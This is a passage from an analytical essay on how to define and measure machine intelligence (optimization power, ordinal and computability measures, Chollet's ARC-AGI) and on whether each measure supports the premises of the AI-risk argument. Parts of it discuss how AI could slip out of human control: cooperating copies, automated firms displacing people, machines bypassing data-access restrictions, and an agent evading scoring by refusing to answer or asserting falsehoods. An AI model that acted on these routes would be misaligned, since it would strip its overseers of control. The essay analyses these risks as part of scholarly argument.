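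But somebody has to supply the default distribution, which one reader of the post calls "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score for getting one depends on an estimate of how common tacos are. It is also unclear what "not acting" means. Suppose an AI takes over a chemical plant and keeps it running exactly as before. The AI has achieved almost nothing if the default is that the old staff would have carried on. But if the default is random commands to the valves, an intact plant is a very small target, so the AI gets a high score.

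Another reader objected that somebody who could predict an agent perfectly would never find its success surprising, so nothing would count as optimisation. The answer was that the default leaves the agent out on purpose, so knowing about the agent doesn't lower its score. That meets the objection, but it requires imagining a world that is the same except that the agent is missing.

Other variants try to account for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking ignores. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Under a measure based only on ranking, securing the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while tossing a coin between the best and the worst averages 0.79 bits. An agent with these utilities would still refuse the gamble, because its expected utility is 2 and the middle outcome's is 3.

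Utilities are difficult to use in a measure of optimization because their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. One variant in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sets the worst outcome's utility to zero, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The post was motivated by the idea that the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best. On this variant, the second best outcome scores 0 bits however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

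The post rejects the variant for a different reason. Adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability changes the scores. The post claims that this can make them arbitrarily low, but under its own formula they approach Yudkowsky's original scores. Another proposal, by John Wentworth, equates an extra bit with an extra unit of utility. Multiplying all utilities by ten therefore makes every difference in bits ten times as large, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

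### Working out what an agent wants

A tester also needs to know the agent's preferences. Otherwise, one could credit any sequence of 30 coin flips to a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and so achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to assume a mind only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens. The tester uses part of the evidence to infer the preferences and part to infer the power, and the rest has to fit what was inferred. The theory that a lottery wanted six particular numbers to win fails this test, because stating the wish takes as long as stating the result. The theory that a coin wants to land heads also fails if one can simply say that it always does.

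A reader pointed out that the number of bits is not the probability that an optimiser is present. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a later formal measure that can work with a class of candidate utility functions when the true one is unknown. They also provide algorithms for computing it in causal models. However, it measures how goal-directed a system is, while the danger premise is about how much a system can bring about.

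Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and he treats it as a gold standard for judging practical methods. Like Υ, the measure therefore has trouble meeting the requirement that people can apply X to real systems.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with bits. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists, such as a bee that builds hives but not dams, or Deep Blue, which could only play chess. "Efficient" excludes brute force. Natural selection has produced remarkable designs, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figures, about $10^{44}$ experiments. Human engineers with the same time and experiments would do far better.

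The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopts the same definition. If two agents achieve the same amount but one needs far more resources, the one that uses fewer seems to be optimizing more intelligently. The suggested formula for intelligence is optimization power divided by resources used.

Suppose a program on a phone gets 10 bits from 1 unit of computing, and a program in a data centre gets 20 bits from 100 units. The phone program scores 10 bits per unit and the data-centre program 0.2, so the phone program is 50 times as intelligent by this measure. But the data-centre program hits a target about 1,000 times smaller, and it would be the one to worry about if both programs had goals that conflicted with ours. Goertzel's efficient measure had the same drawback.

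Dividing optimization power by the number of picks also gives odd results for blind search. One random pick from a very large set of outcomes is worth about 1.4 bits on average, the best of 1,000 picks about 11 bits, and the best of a million about 21. Per pick, that is 1.4, 0.011 and 0.00002 bits. The search method is the same each time, but its measured intelligence is highest for a single pick and falls almost to zero as the search runs longer.

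This division can bring back the equivocation. Suppose an AI doubles its bits whenever its owners triple its computing power, getting 10, 20, 40 and 80 bits from 1, 3, 9 and 27 units. Its raw power grows eightfold while its efficiency falls from 10 bits per unit to about 3. The growth premise is true of this AI if X is raw power and false if X is efficiency. Someone who cites better algorithms to support the growth premise, and results alone to support the danger premise, has used "intelligence" in two senses.

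Yudkowsky avoids equivocation by using separate names for raw power and efficiency, but the argument then needs a premise linking them. Raw power is efficiency multiplied by resources, so an efficient machine is also powerful only if it gets enough resources and stays efficient as it uses them. Whether it will depends on chips, money and access to both.

MIRI defends working with an imprecise definition by citing self-driving cars. In 1995 a car crossed the United States under its own control for 98.2% of the trip, and engineers made such progress without agreeing on what counted as self-driving. This is a fair defence of vagueness, but it does not help when a definition contains two distinct quantities and two premises need different ones.

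### Dropping the word "intelligence"

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use the term "optimization power" in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* to avoid the word "intelligence". They cite research showing that people associate intelligence with being creative, careful and socially competent, and dissociate it from dishonesty. The associations also vary between cultures. Chinese people, for example, tend to include modesty and perseverance. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly on the grounds that criminality in humans is associated with lower IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that IQ and human social systems have little to do with machines.

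They therefore write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence", meaning a machine that is extremely good at getting whatever it aims for, in many settings. The phrase doesn't imply that the machine will be honest, respond to moral argument, or decide that it has made enough paperclips, and the machine need not be sentient.

This change of wording helps answer Müller and Cannon, who objected that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A superoptimizer has that ability only if it serves the machine's goals. The change does not make the other premises any easier to establish. The definition alone does not imply that a superoptimizer could transform all the matter within its reach, a claim Muehlhauser and Helm attribute to other writers when they compare the machine to an unstoppable genie.

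The phrase "optimization power" has also changed meaning. Muehlhauser and Helm use it to mean a general ability to achieve goals rather than the number of bits in an outcome. They say that Legg and Hutter's informal definition captures this meaning but that the formula for Υ doesn't, because Υ covers only the pursuit of rewards, leaving out goals about the state of the world, and puts the agent outside the physical world.

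### Bostrom's optimization power

Bostrom uses the phrase for something else again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives his equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the effort that people, and eventually the system itself, put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A company that hires more AI researchers increases optimization power in this sense, even if its machines can't yet achieve any more than before. The claim that AI will have "vastly more optimization power" could therefore be about what the machine can achieve or about the effort put into improving it.

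Bostrom expects growth to accelerate after a "crossover", when most of the effort to improve a system comes from the system itself. The reading guide gives an example of a system far from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast.

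Benthall (2017) shows in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that intelligence grows exponentially if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the easy improvements come first, growth is linear. For example, suppose effort equals intelligence and recalcitrance is 10. A system with an intelligence of 100 gains 10 a year, and at 1,000 it gains 100 a year. If recalcitrance is instead one tenth of intelligence, the system gains 10 a year at both levels.

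Benthall says that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom does expect it for intelligence gains from better diet, drugs and the internet, though he thinks the recalcitrance of AI is likely to fall. Benthall's more serious complaint is that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Without units, whether growth counts as exponential or linear depends on the choice of scale.

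Benthall also argues that a system can do little to improve its own predictions by changing its code, because its calculations can at best be perfect, its hardware limits its speed, and better data has to come from outside. These limits are real, but a system could still be far from them, and it might be able to buy hardware and collect data.

Yudkowsky's later case for an intelligence explosion does not rest on counting bits either. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates the growth premise as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement yields. It compares this with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer.

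A sceptic might say that gains rise only with the logarithm of effort. Then 1,000 units of effort yield a gain of 9.97, and adding this gain to the effort raises the next gain only to 9.98. Blind search follows this pattern when we measure its results in bits. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The example is some evidence that returns don't always shrink so quickly, but it is weak evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because evolution was not using its gains to improve its own process.

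### Intelligence, wealth and power

The economist Robin Hanson raised another objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. One reader answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, as when somebody buys a phone instead of inventing one. But then the engineers' work counts toward the buyer's intelligence.

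An example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the problem. Someone has two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by that person's preferences, and the other delivers a taco. Yudkowsky's original measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the first, but owning that button would make the person powerful without making them any more intelligent.

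Yudkowsky's answer was to divide by resources. Hanson replied that this made little sense and suggested using a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. Such a function might show the following for the two programs in the earlier example:

| Units of computing | Phone program | Data-centre program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| 100 | 12 bits | 20 bits |

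The phone program is better with little computing power and the data-centre program is better with a lot, but neither program's ratio of bits to resources shows this.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by resources is "handwaving". A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion calculations has the same ratio as one that gets 40 bits from one trillion, but the first may be much better designed. He thinks he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources. If that means doing better at every level of resources, the two programs in the table can't be ranked. An ordering also has no units, so it can't measure how much "far more" is.

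He has doubts about production functions too. They need a common scale of value for different inputs and outputs, and economists usually use market prices. But somebody has to set those prices, and may set them badly. Information is especially hard to price, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Data on what employers pay for human IQ don't cover minds outside the human range. These are good objections to using one production function for everything an agent does, but they have less force for a single task with a single input, as in the table. Hanson's approach suits the danger premise well because it measures what a system could do with the resources it might obtain, but it gives a separate curve for each task rather than a single measure.

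Some critics accept that machines may become far more intelligent but question the consequences. *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of the reading guide, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made a similar point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is instead skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together, so training AI to be good at tasks such as coding need not make it powerful.

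A reader replied that people need authority because no one person has all the abilities a large project requires. An AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work towards the same goals. The reply is strong if the copies share goals and cooperate, which the reader assumes.

Patel's own historical example supports part of it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire and outcompete other countries. Patel similarly expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. People could lose control to such firms even if no single AI system in them were good at gaining power, and measuring each system's optimization power separately would give little warning.

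## Computability classes and ordinals as measures that count against an intelligence explosion

Critics of the risk argument can also choose a formal measure. Hutter's ceiling on Υ limits how far intelligence can rise, but a machine seems unable to design anything more intelligent than itself on two other measures. One comes from the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and the other from the mathematician Samuel Alexander, who also worked with Hutter on the symmetric version of Υ.

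### Ranking minds by what they can compute

In a 2012 argument, Bringsjord ranks minds by computational class, meaning the problems a system could solve with unlimited time and memory. All ordinary computers share one class, the Turing level, because with enough memory each can simulate any other. None can solve the halting problem. Mathematicians have defined hypothetical machines that could solve it, for example by completing infinitely many steps and then continuing, and these are above the Turing level.

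Bringsjord's main argument, as Chalmers summarises it, is that a machine at the Turing level can never create one above it. Bringsjord takes far-greater-than-human intelligence to require a machine above that level, so a series of machines, each creating the next, could not lead from human-level AI to superintelligence. A secondary argument is that humans are above the Turing level and AI is confined to it, so AI can never match human intelligence.

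The mathematical step is sound if creating a machine means writing a program for it. Any program a computer outputs will run on an ordinary computer, and no such program can solve the halting problem.

In a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Bringsjord and two co-authors argue for a weaker claim, that it is not certain that people will create human-level AI. They suppose that human minds are infinite-step machines, that AI is at the Turing level, and that people build AI by a process at the Turing level. These suppositions are consistent with one another, and together they imply that AI never reaches the human level. The conclusion is true, but few people thought human-level AI was certain, and consistent suppositions can still be very improbable. The chapter adds that nobody has refuted the first supposition beyond reasonable doubt.

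### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers's main reply is that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If humans are at the Turing level, then that level can include mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top. A machine far more intelligent than Einstein could be an ordinary computer with a better program.

The history of AI since 2012 supports this reply. Bringsjord and his co-authors pointed out that no machine at the time could write a program to compute a simple function from its mathematical description, which is an exercise for beginners. AI systems now do this routinely and write far larger programs as well, yet they run on computers of the same computational class. If X is computational class, AI has made no progress since 2012.

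Chalmers also questions whether a computer can create only things at its own level. The mathematics applies to a machine that has only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could observe and manipulate the physical world might find a natural process that no computer can simulate, and use it to build a machine of a higher class. This requires that such processes exist, but so does Bringsjord's secondary argument, at least if human minds are part of nature, and in that case Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers could not build such processes into an AI.

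He sees little reason to place humans above the Turing level. The usual argument for doing so starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out the version developed by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose. For any program that proves only true statements of arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can see that this statement is true, so the human mind is not equivalent to the program.

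But people can see this only if they know that the program never proves anything false. A person could be equivalent to some program without knowing which one, or without being able to tell whether it makes mistakes. Chalmers thinks that arguments of this kind fail. According to *Will AI Succeed?*, the "yes" side of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord is to argue "no", no proof that cognition is uncomputable has been generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

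It is also unclear what difference a higher class would make in practice. A person answers a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and some ordinary program gives the same answers, even if it is only a huge lookup table. The classes differ only when there are infinitely many questions. Strictly speaking, real computers don't reach the Turing level, because their memory is finite. They belong with the finite-state automata, which Rapaport, replying to Bringsjord, puts in a separate category below that level.

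Bringsjord and his co-authors want believers in superintelligence to say which functions it could compute that humans cannot. Faster hardware alone would not satisfy them. They would not call aliens ultraintelligent for playing perfect chess by checking every continuation, since we already know that algorithm. Perhaps they are right about the word, but I. J. Good was worried about control, and aliens with that much computing power could presumably use it for other things.

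They come close to conceding this in a footnote. They imagine machines that break through all restrictions on access to the world's data and exploit what they find, with unprecedented results. They say this "may in fact even be likely to materialize", but they don't count it as superintelligence because the machines compute no fundamentally new kind of function. That distinction would not reassure someone who feared losing control of such machines.

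### Counting past infinity

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) offers a finer scale. Its measure depends on what an agent knows, unlike Υ, which depends on what an agent does. The agents sit in an empty room, without observations or rewards, and list facts forever. Everything they know is true, they know all its logical consequences, and some computer program could print the whole list.

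The scores are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers. The count continues with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, reaches ω·2 after all of those, and reaches ω² much later. Programs can represent some ordinals. A program represents an ordinal if everything it prints is also a program that represents an ordinal, and its own ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those its outputs represent.

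| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| $P_0$ | Nothing | 0 |
| $P_1$ | $P_0$ | 1 |
| $P_2$ | $P_1$ | 2 |
| $P_\omega$ | $P_0$, $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on, forever | ω |
| $P_{\omega+1}$ | $P_\omega$ | ω + 1 |

$P_0$ qualifies because it has no outputs to break the rule. $P_\omega$ is only a few lines long, since a loop can wrap one more "print" instruction around the previous program on each pass. Ordinals with programs of this kind are called computable, and the programs are their codes.

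An agent's intelligence is, roughly, the limit of the computable ordinals whose codes it can recognise as codes. More exactly, it is the smallest ordinal above all of them:

$$\|A\| = \min\{\alpha : \alpha > |p| \text{ for every program } p \text{ that } A \text{ knows to be a code}\}$$

where |p| is the ordinal that p stands for. Leaving deduction aside, an agent that recognised only $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ would score 3. One that also recognised $P_\omega$ would score ω + 1. Recognition is the hard part, because no program can list all the codes and nothing else. Such a program would be a code itself, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would then have to be larger than itself.

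Alexander calls this intelligence because naming ever larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, generalisation and creativity. Anyone can go from ω + 1 to ω + 2, but getting to ω·2 requires noticing the pattern and jumping past it. The same kind of jump leads from ω·2, ω·3 and so on to ω². *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares this to a ladder on which every agent has a rung it can't reach.

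In Chalmers's chain of machines, gains of at least δ eventually add up to superintelligence. Gains measured in ordinals need not, since scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on rise by 1 forever and never reach ω. In Alexander's illustration, a master agent could spend eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all of them less intelligent than itself.

### Why the designer outranks its design

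The main theorem is that a parent agent has a higher score than a child agent if the parent knows the child's code and knows that the child is truthful. The proof needs only one fact about ordinals, which the parent must know: a program that prints only codes for ordinals is itself a code for an ordinal.

1. Imagine ordering the child to list every program that it knows to be a code.
2. The parent knows how the child works, so it can write a program, Q, that prints the same list. It doesn't have to run Q. Pasting the child's code into a simulator is enough.
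3. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything Q prints is a code. It can conclude that Q is a code too.
4. Q's ordinal is the smallest one above everything on the child's list, which is exactly the child's score.
5. The parent's score is above the ordinal of every code it recognises, including Q. It is therefore above the child's score.

For example, if the child recognised only $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$, its score would be 3. Q would print those three programs, so it would represent 3, and the parent would score at least 4.

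It follows that no agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness, because an agent that knew both would outrank itself. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that no agent can know both. This result also weakens the Lucas–Penrose argument, since a truthful machine that knew its own code could not know that it was truthful.

Ordinals have no infinite descending sequences. Any step down from ω, for instance, leads to a finite number, from which only finitely many steps remain. A chain of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next therefore can't go on forever. This result doesn't involve intelligence, so Alexander expects it to matter even to people who reject the measure.

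In an intelligence explosion, the argument goes, a machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and would want it to believe no mathematical falsehoods. The successor then ranks below its designer, and the next one lower still. Rewriting itself doesn't help a machine avoid this, because the rewritten version counts as a successor. Choosing at random among several designs doesn't help either, since a designer that knows the result will be truthful must know that every candidate is. Alexander concludes that an explosion is "at least not a foregone conclusion".

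Two machines could avoid this limit by each writing half of a successor and keeping that half secret, so that neither knew the whole code. Alexander compares this collaboration to the Knight–Darwin Law, the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever without occasionally having two parents. If both machines came from a single ancestor, though, their successor might still rank below that ancestor. Alexander speculates that people could limit the danger by building only one such machine.

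### What designers know about their designs

Developers create today's AI systems by writing a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well. Nobody fully understands the resulting network, but the proof's assumption that designers know the code still holds. The parent in the proof only has to copy the child's code into a simulator, and a company that has trained a model has the complete file.

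The other assumption, that the parent knows the child will never assert a mathematical falsehood, fails. Developers can test a model on thousands of problems and find that it is usually right, but this doesn't show that it is always right, and real models make mistakes. A model that makes them has no score, since the measure covers only truthful agents. If a model happened to be truthful without its developers knowing it, the theorem would not apply, and the model could score higher than they do.

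It is possible to create a truthful agent without knowing that it is truthful. Given any agent, a trivial program that prints every possible program will eventually print one for a truthful agent that outranks it, but without identifying which one. Natural selection also produced mathematicians without using any theorems. Training resembles these processes more than the careful design in the proof, since it doesn't require a guarantee of truthfulness.

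A child machine can also learn from the world after its creation. Alexander answers that it will have made only finitely many observations at any time, and that we could tell the parent what they were. But that would compare the child with a better-informed parent, while the growth premise is about the machines as they are. A child that has read a new mathematics book may outrank a parent that has not.

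Even if both assumptions hold, the ban on endless chains does little to prevent an explosion, which needs only enough generations to far surpass humans. If the first machine scores ω, the second can score a million, which leaves room for a million more generations.

Those later generations could also be far more capable than the first. Alexander accepts that a child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure. Because the agents know every consequence of what they know, a proof that takes a second counts the same as one that takes a billion years. A short program that derives everything that follows from the standard axioms of mathematics comes close to being such an agent. If the axioms are true, it scores at least as high as any mathematician whose knowledge of ordinals follows from them, but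 it would take an extremely long time to print anything useful. It would be easy to control, so the danger premise also fails on this measure.

Even scoring a real agent would require its cooperation. Alexander imagines commanding the agent to list every relevant fact it knows, then cutting off its sensory input. An agent that refuses to answer, or deliberately asserts a falsehood such as 1 = 0, gets no score.

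A critic who uses either measure against the risk argument must also assume that a machine ranked no higher than its makers can't get out of their control. Without that assumption, the critic commits the equivocation that Müller and Cannon criticize. Bringsjord's data-hungry machines and Alexander's faster, more capable children both suggest that the assumption is false. A precise definition can settle whether machines will gain more of some quantity, but that settles the growth premise only if the quantity is what makes them hard to control.

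## Skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much is learned from how little

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other hard things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers did the learning. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds a formal measure on this difference. It defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently the system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

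Chollet considers skill alone poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. AlphaGo scores low on Υ because it can play only one game. Chollet's measure would lower its score even for Go, because it needed an enormous amount of practice to become skilled.

### What goes into the formula

A task presents situations and scores the responses. An intelligent system trains on some of these situations and produces a "skill program", which then has to handle new ones alone. If the system is a procedure for training neural networks, for example, the skill program is a finished network. The system's intelligence is

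$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \,\frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks T that the tester cares about. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability, so a system that succeeds half the time gets half the credit.

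The fraction contains generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Chollet measures each in bits, using Kolmogorov complexity, and divides it by the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

- Generalization difficulty is how much of that program is still missing, given the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training situations perfectly.
- Priors are how much of it the untrained system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
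- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system does not yet have, added up step by step. A repeated lesson counts only if the system failed to absorb it before.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", but it fails on a test point of −0.1 labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one classifies −0.1 correctly. If the simplest rule had also passed the test, the generalization difficulty would be zero and the task would earn no credit.

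No program can compute GD, P or E in general, because all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity. The rest is easier, because the tester chooses the scope, the values and the skill levels, and can estimate skill by running the finished program on many new situations. Chollet hopes for a "computable approximation" of the formula and advises comparing only systems that start with similar priors, because prior knowledge is hard to quantify. The scope should consist of tasks that matter to humans, so toy environments need not dominate the score the way they dominate Υ.

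### Equal skill, unequal scores

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems start with 200 of those bits. Both always reach the same level of skill, and solving the task is worth 1. The fast learner absorbs everything the first time, so its experience is the 800 bits it lacked. The slow learner absorbs half of the new material in each lesson and must repeat the rest, so its experience is 800 + 400 + 200 and so on, which adds up to 1,600 bits. A third, ready-made system has the whole solution built in.

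| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Ready-made system | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the fast learner is 1.8 times as intelligent as the slow one, and the ready-made system has no intelligence. Yet all three end up able to do the same task. If that task were breaking into a bank's computers, they would be equally dangerous to the bank.

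### The ARC-AGI tests

The practical stand-in for the formula is a series of tests called ARC-AGI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as versatile as a person.) Chollet's paper introduced the original version. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid without getting any cell wrong. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. Every task has a different rule, which limits the value of practice. The rules rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

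ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games, and the player isn't given the rules or even the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, none of them chosen for skill at puzzles.

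The last column below comes from the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Version | Human baseline | Earlier best score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A typical person solves most tasks | 33%, before the 2024 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved each task within two attempts | 24%, in the 2025 competition | 95.8% |
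| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Median number of actions among people who finished the level | 0.51%, in March 2026 | 100% |

The 100% score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

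ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter. Human players received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, and the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. So Astra is more efficient than people in actions but far less efficient in energy. Chollet's formula counts information, but his paper lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things one might want to economise on. An argument that used "efficient learner" without specifying the resource could still equivocate.

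Systems with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without neural networks that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The top three competition entries of 2025 scored about the same on the private tasks, but cost more than 5,000 times as much per task.

### What each jump changed

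The competition began in 2024 as a test of whether AGI needs new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) announced that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. ARC Prize (2025) later wrote that the benchmark had pinpointed the arrival of reasoning systems, models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and ranked that advance with the invention of language models. The question then shifted from whether machines could handle unfamiliar puzzles at all to how far the new method would go.

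In 2025 the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The organisers highlighted "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly revises its answer, and wrote that "refinement is intelligence". A year later, four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four modest graphics processors and no internet access. It credits the result to many complementary design choices rather than any single one.

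The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was much faster. The best verified score was 7.78% in July 2026, two months before Astra scored 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The debate then turned to whether the model or the harness deserved the credit. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case against the model, since Astra scored eight times as much as its predecessor with the standard harness. But Zeng and colleagues had already reached about 99% on the public games with older models, using a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Which of them deserves the credit hardly matters for the danger premise,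 because people would have to control the model and its software together.

The results also did not persuade everyone that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize itself does not claim that it has, because the games are small, predictable and closed-ended. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model seemed a genuine advance but asked how robust its ability would be outside such tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that Chollet's whole approach may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

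More basically, the tests don't control for prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which measures experience within a game but ignores everything a language model learned in training. That knowledge counts as priors if we treat the trained model as the system, and as experience if we treat the training procedure as the system. Under the formal measure, both lower the score to the extent that the knowledge is relevant. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, therefore regards even the oldest version as unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data. Vakde's small model, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, scores 44%.

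### Dangerous without learning anything

A machine can be highly capable without learning efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly at simple games. The harness explains part of the gap, as the title suggests. Even so, the model's score of 7.78% would not have been a good reason to call it harmless.

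The opposite mismatch also occurs. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, yet both scored 61 on a broad index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models in the title and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

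*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) explains the problem by distinguishing a flow from a stock. Learning efficiency is a flow, like the rate at which water enters a tank, and what has already been learned is the stock. A finished model that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, but it keeps everything it has learned. People would have to control the stock, because a model that already knew how to break into every important computer network could do so without learning anything more. Babies learn very efficiently, yet adults can usually control them.

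Efficiency does matter once a conflict begins. People trying to regain control would change passwords, cut connections and try things the machine had never seen, and a fast learner would adapt sooner. That supports the weaker premise that systems are dangerous if they both have great skill and learn efficiently, but not the premise that efficiency alone makes them dangerous.

Much as with Υ, the orthogonality thesis holds for methods of learning but not for every system with a goal of its own, because Chollet assumes, without modeling why, that the system tries to produce skilled programs.

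### Chollet and the intelligence explosion

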